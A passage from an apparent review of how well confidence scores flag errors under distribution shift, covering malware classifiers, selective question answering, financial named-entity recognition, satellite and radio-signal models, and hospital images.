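| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin, distance from boundary | 30.4% | 23.1% | 5.18 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
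| Drebin, credibility | 32.2% | 38.2% | 5.17 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DeepDrebin, softmax confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% | 4.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility | 38.4% | 45.4% | 4.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Rejecting labels with low credibility raised F1 by six or seven points, while using the ordinary scores to reject labels lowered it by about seven. However, credibility was no better than the ordinary scores at ranking errors, and its ranking deteriorated faster.

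These results are compatible because rejecting a correct detection of malware lowers F1, while rejecting a correct "benign" label doesn't change it. Credibility probably rejects fewer detections because it compares each app with others of its predicted class. The same effect may explain part of Transcendent's advantage. A higher F1 on accepted labels therefore doesn't show that a score is better at finding errors.

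The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the credibility versions also chose different apps for labelling. Herzog and colleagues also replaced Transcendent's threshold search, which needs labelled data, with a rule that uses only past scores. They therefore tested credibility as a score rather than the complete system.

None of the 16 scores in the study was good at finding errors. On average, the 400 apps that a score rated least reliable contained at most 31% of a month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. One score, based on distance from the centre of each class in the training data, performed worst on the labels it rated most reliable. Of the top 1%, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the overall error rate. Many misclassified apps evidently looked typical of the training data.

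A score can also deteriorate while the classifier improves. On an older collection, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is no better than chance. Monitoring only F1 would not have revealed this. On the same collection, Drebin with credibility had the lowest excess AURC of the methods tested, whatever the number of new labels. The choice of data therefore affects how credibility compares with other scores.

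### Questions from mixed sources

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) shows why a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is hard to handle. The study used BERT, a language model trained to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. The training questions came from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, including news and trivia. The texts were real, but the half-and-half mixture was artificial.

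At a softmax confidence of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 45% for the other questions. Any single threshold therefore accepted too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Softmax confidence worked about as well as the alternative when all the questions came from one source, so the problem was comparing scores across sources.

The alternative was a calibrator, a small classifier trained to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%.

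| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The additional collection always differed from the test collection, so examples from one unfamiliar source helped with another. Part of the gain depended on passage length, which differs between collections. Without passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. A real system whose sources have similar passage lengths might benefit less.

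Kamath and colleagues also tested unsupported outputs directly by including questions that the passage did not answer. The best threshold on the calibrator's score gave the right response to 54.0% of a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, compared with 53.1% for softmax and 48.9% for a majority baseline. Both scores were therefore poor indicators of missing evidence.

In one comparison, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 questions on which the system had abstained although its answer would have counted as correct. In 25 of them, the passage contained too little evidence to answer the question, so low confidence was appropriate.

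### Names in financial text

Zheng, Li and colleagues found a similar problem in models that extract the names of people, organizations and places (*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, August 2026). They trained the models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings and tested them on filings, financial news and tweets. The differences between these texts were natural, but the tweets covered general topics rather than finance.

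One experiment compared a BERT model with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model that writes out a list of names. BERT's score was its softmax confidence, and Qwen's was the average probability of the tokens in each name. The table gives F1 for finding names and failure AUROC for how well each score separates right names from wrong ones.

| Text | BERT F1 | BERT failure AUROC | Qwen F1 | Qwen failure AUROC |
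| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filings | 70.3% | 0.922 | 37.4% | 0.801 |
| News | 38.3% | 0.633 | 22.6% | 0.690 |
| Tweets | 24.1% | 0.615 | 26.7% | 0.721 |

BERT's confidence was excellent at identifying errors on familiar text but only modestly better than chance on other text. The weaker model's score lost less of this ability. This advantage may not carry over to larger models, because a version of Qwen three times the size reached a failure AUROC of only 0.638 on tweets in a single run.

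When Zheng and colleagues scored all the tokens in Qwen's output instead of each name's tokens, failure AUROC was higher on filings (0.839) but lower on tweets (0.626). A likely reason is that much of the output is fixed formatting, to which the model assigns a probability near 1 whatever the text. A developer who tested only on filings would have chosen the score that did worse on tweets.

Agreement between five repeated answers was better calibrated overall. But on news and tweets, accuracy dropped among the names on which the answers agreed most. The model consistently mistook prominent capitalized words for people or organizations.

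Qwen also produced some names that did not occur in the source sentence. The third of names with the lowest confidence contained 61% of these on filings and 67% on tweets, but only 39% on news, compared with the 33% expected if confidence were unrelated to whether a name occurred in the source.

Abstention helped when the model could still do the task. On filings, 34.3% of all sentences had at least one error, compared with fewer than 2% of the 40% that Qwen's score ranked as most trustworthy. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score identified a useful group of correct ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking for a severe shift before relying on confidence, but they did not build or test such a check.

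### Satellite images and radio signals

Lehmann and colleagues, also in August 2026, tested whether satellite-image models can avoid errors by deferring the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. As the simulated clouds, sensor noise and blur grew more severe, the accuracy gain from deferral fell towards zero, the gain expected from deferring images at random. It became slightly negative for one of the 16 models under clouds and for three others under noise.

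Low accuracy explains part of this result. If the system defers 10% of images and all of them are errors, as with a perfect score, accuracy rises from *a* to *a*/0.9, which is the maximum possible gain of *a*/9. This limit was 9.3 percentage points on clear images, where accuracy was 84%, but only 1.7 points under the heaviest clouds, where accuracy was 15%.

The blur results are better evidence that the confidence ranking itself got worse, because accuracy was still 47% at the highest blur level. Excess AURC rose from 0.045 at the lowest level to 0.148 at the highest. Failure AUROC would show more clearly how much worse the ranking got.

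Lehmann and colleagues also counted errors made with confidence above 0.9 on altered images whose representations had moved unusually far from those of the clear versions. On average, 9.9% of altered test images produced such errors. A score that measured this movement might catch some of them, but a deployed system has no clear version of each image for comparison.

Confident errors can be even more common under natural shifts. *TrustAgent-RFF* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that identify radio transmitters by small distortions in their signals. The test signals came from the same transmitters as the training signals, but the receiver, distance, day or surroundings had changed. Among outputs with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9, which a threshold of 0.9 would accept, the error rate was 45.4%, 51.9% and 83.9% on three datasets.

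### Medical images from other hospitals

A change of hospital is a natural shift that keeps the correct diagnosis the same. On the tissue images in the FD-Shifts benchmark, DeepGamblers did better than softmax confidence at hospitals represented in the training data but worse at a new one. A hospital that buys a classifier therefore can't rely on a comparison made on the developers' data and needs its own labelled images to find out which score works there.

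Such tests use stored images with known labels. They can show how well a score ranks errors, but not whether doctors who see the score make better decisions.

### Why live systems are harder to check

All the application results above come from stored data for which the researchers had labels. A prospective study would record each score, the decision to accept or defer, and the eventual outcome while people use the system, but several obstacles make such a study difficult.

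Correct labels can arrive late or change. Herzog and colleagues note that antivirus programs revise their verdicts on an app over time. For their simulation, they assumed that analysts label apps immediately and correctly. Their dataset also excluded apps that exactly one antivirus program had flagged, although a good score may be most useful for such doubtful cases.

Labels may also exist for only some of the outputs. In the malware setting, analysts label only the apps that the score selects, so confident errors among the accepted apps stay hidden. In other settings, if a system withholds an answer and nobody follows up the case, no one learns whether the answer would have been right.

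Analysts can estimate the error rate among accepted outputs by checking a random sample of them. Checking only deferred outputs does not measure this rate. Suppose a system accepts 4,500 apps in a month and mislabels 200 of them, an error rate of 4.4%. If analysts check 300 of the accepted apps at random, they will find about 13 errors on average, and their estimate will usually be within 2.3 percentage points of the true rate.

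Jordaney describes how malware authors modify a program once defenders recognize it, so using a detector changes the inputs it later receives.

Seeing a score can also change what users do. A low score may lead a doctor to order another scan that reveals a mistake, while a high score may discourage a second look. Mistakes in confident diagnoses may then go unrecorded, making those diagnoses appear more accurate than they are. Researchers can avoid this by recording scores without showing them during a trial period. To measure how seeing the score affects decisions, they can also show scores for a random half of cases and give every case the same follow-up.
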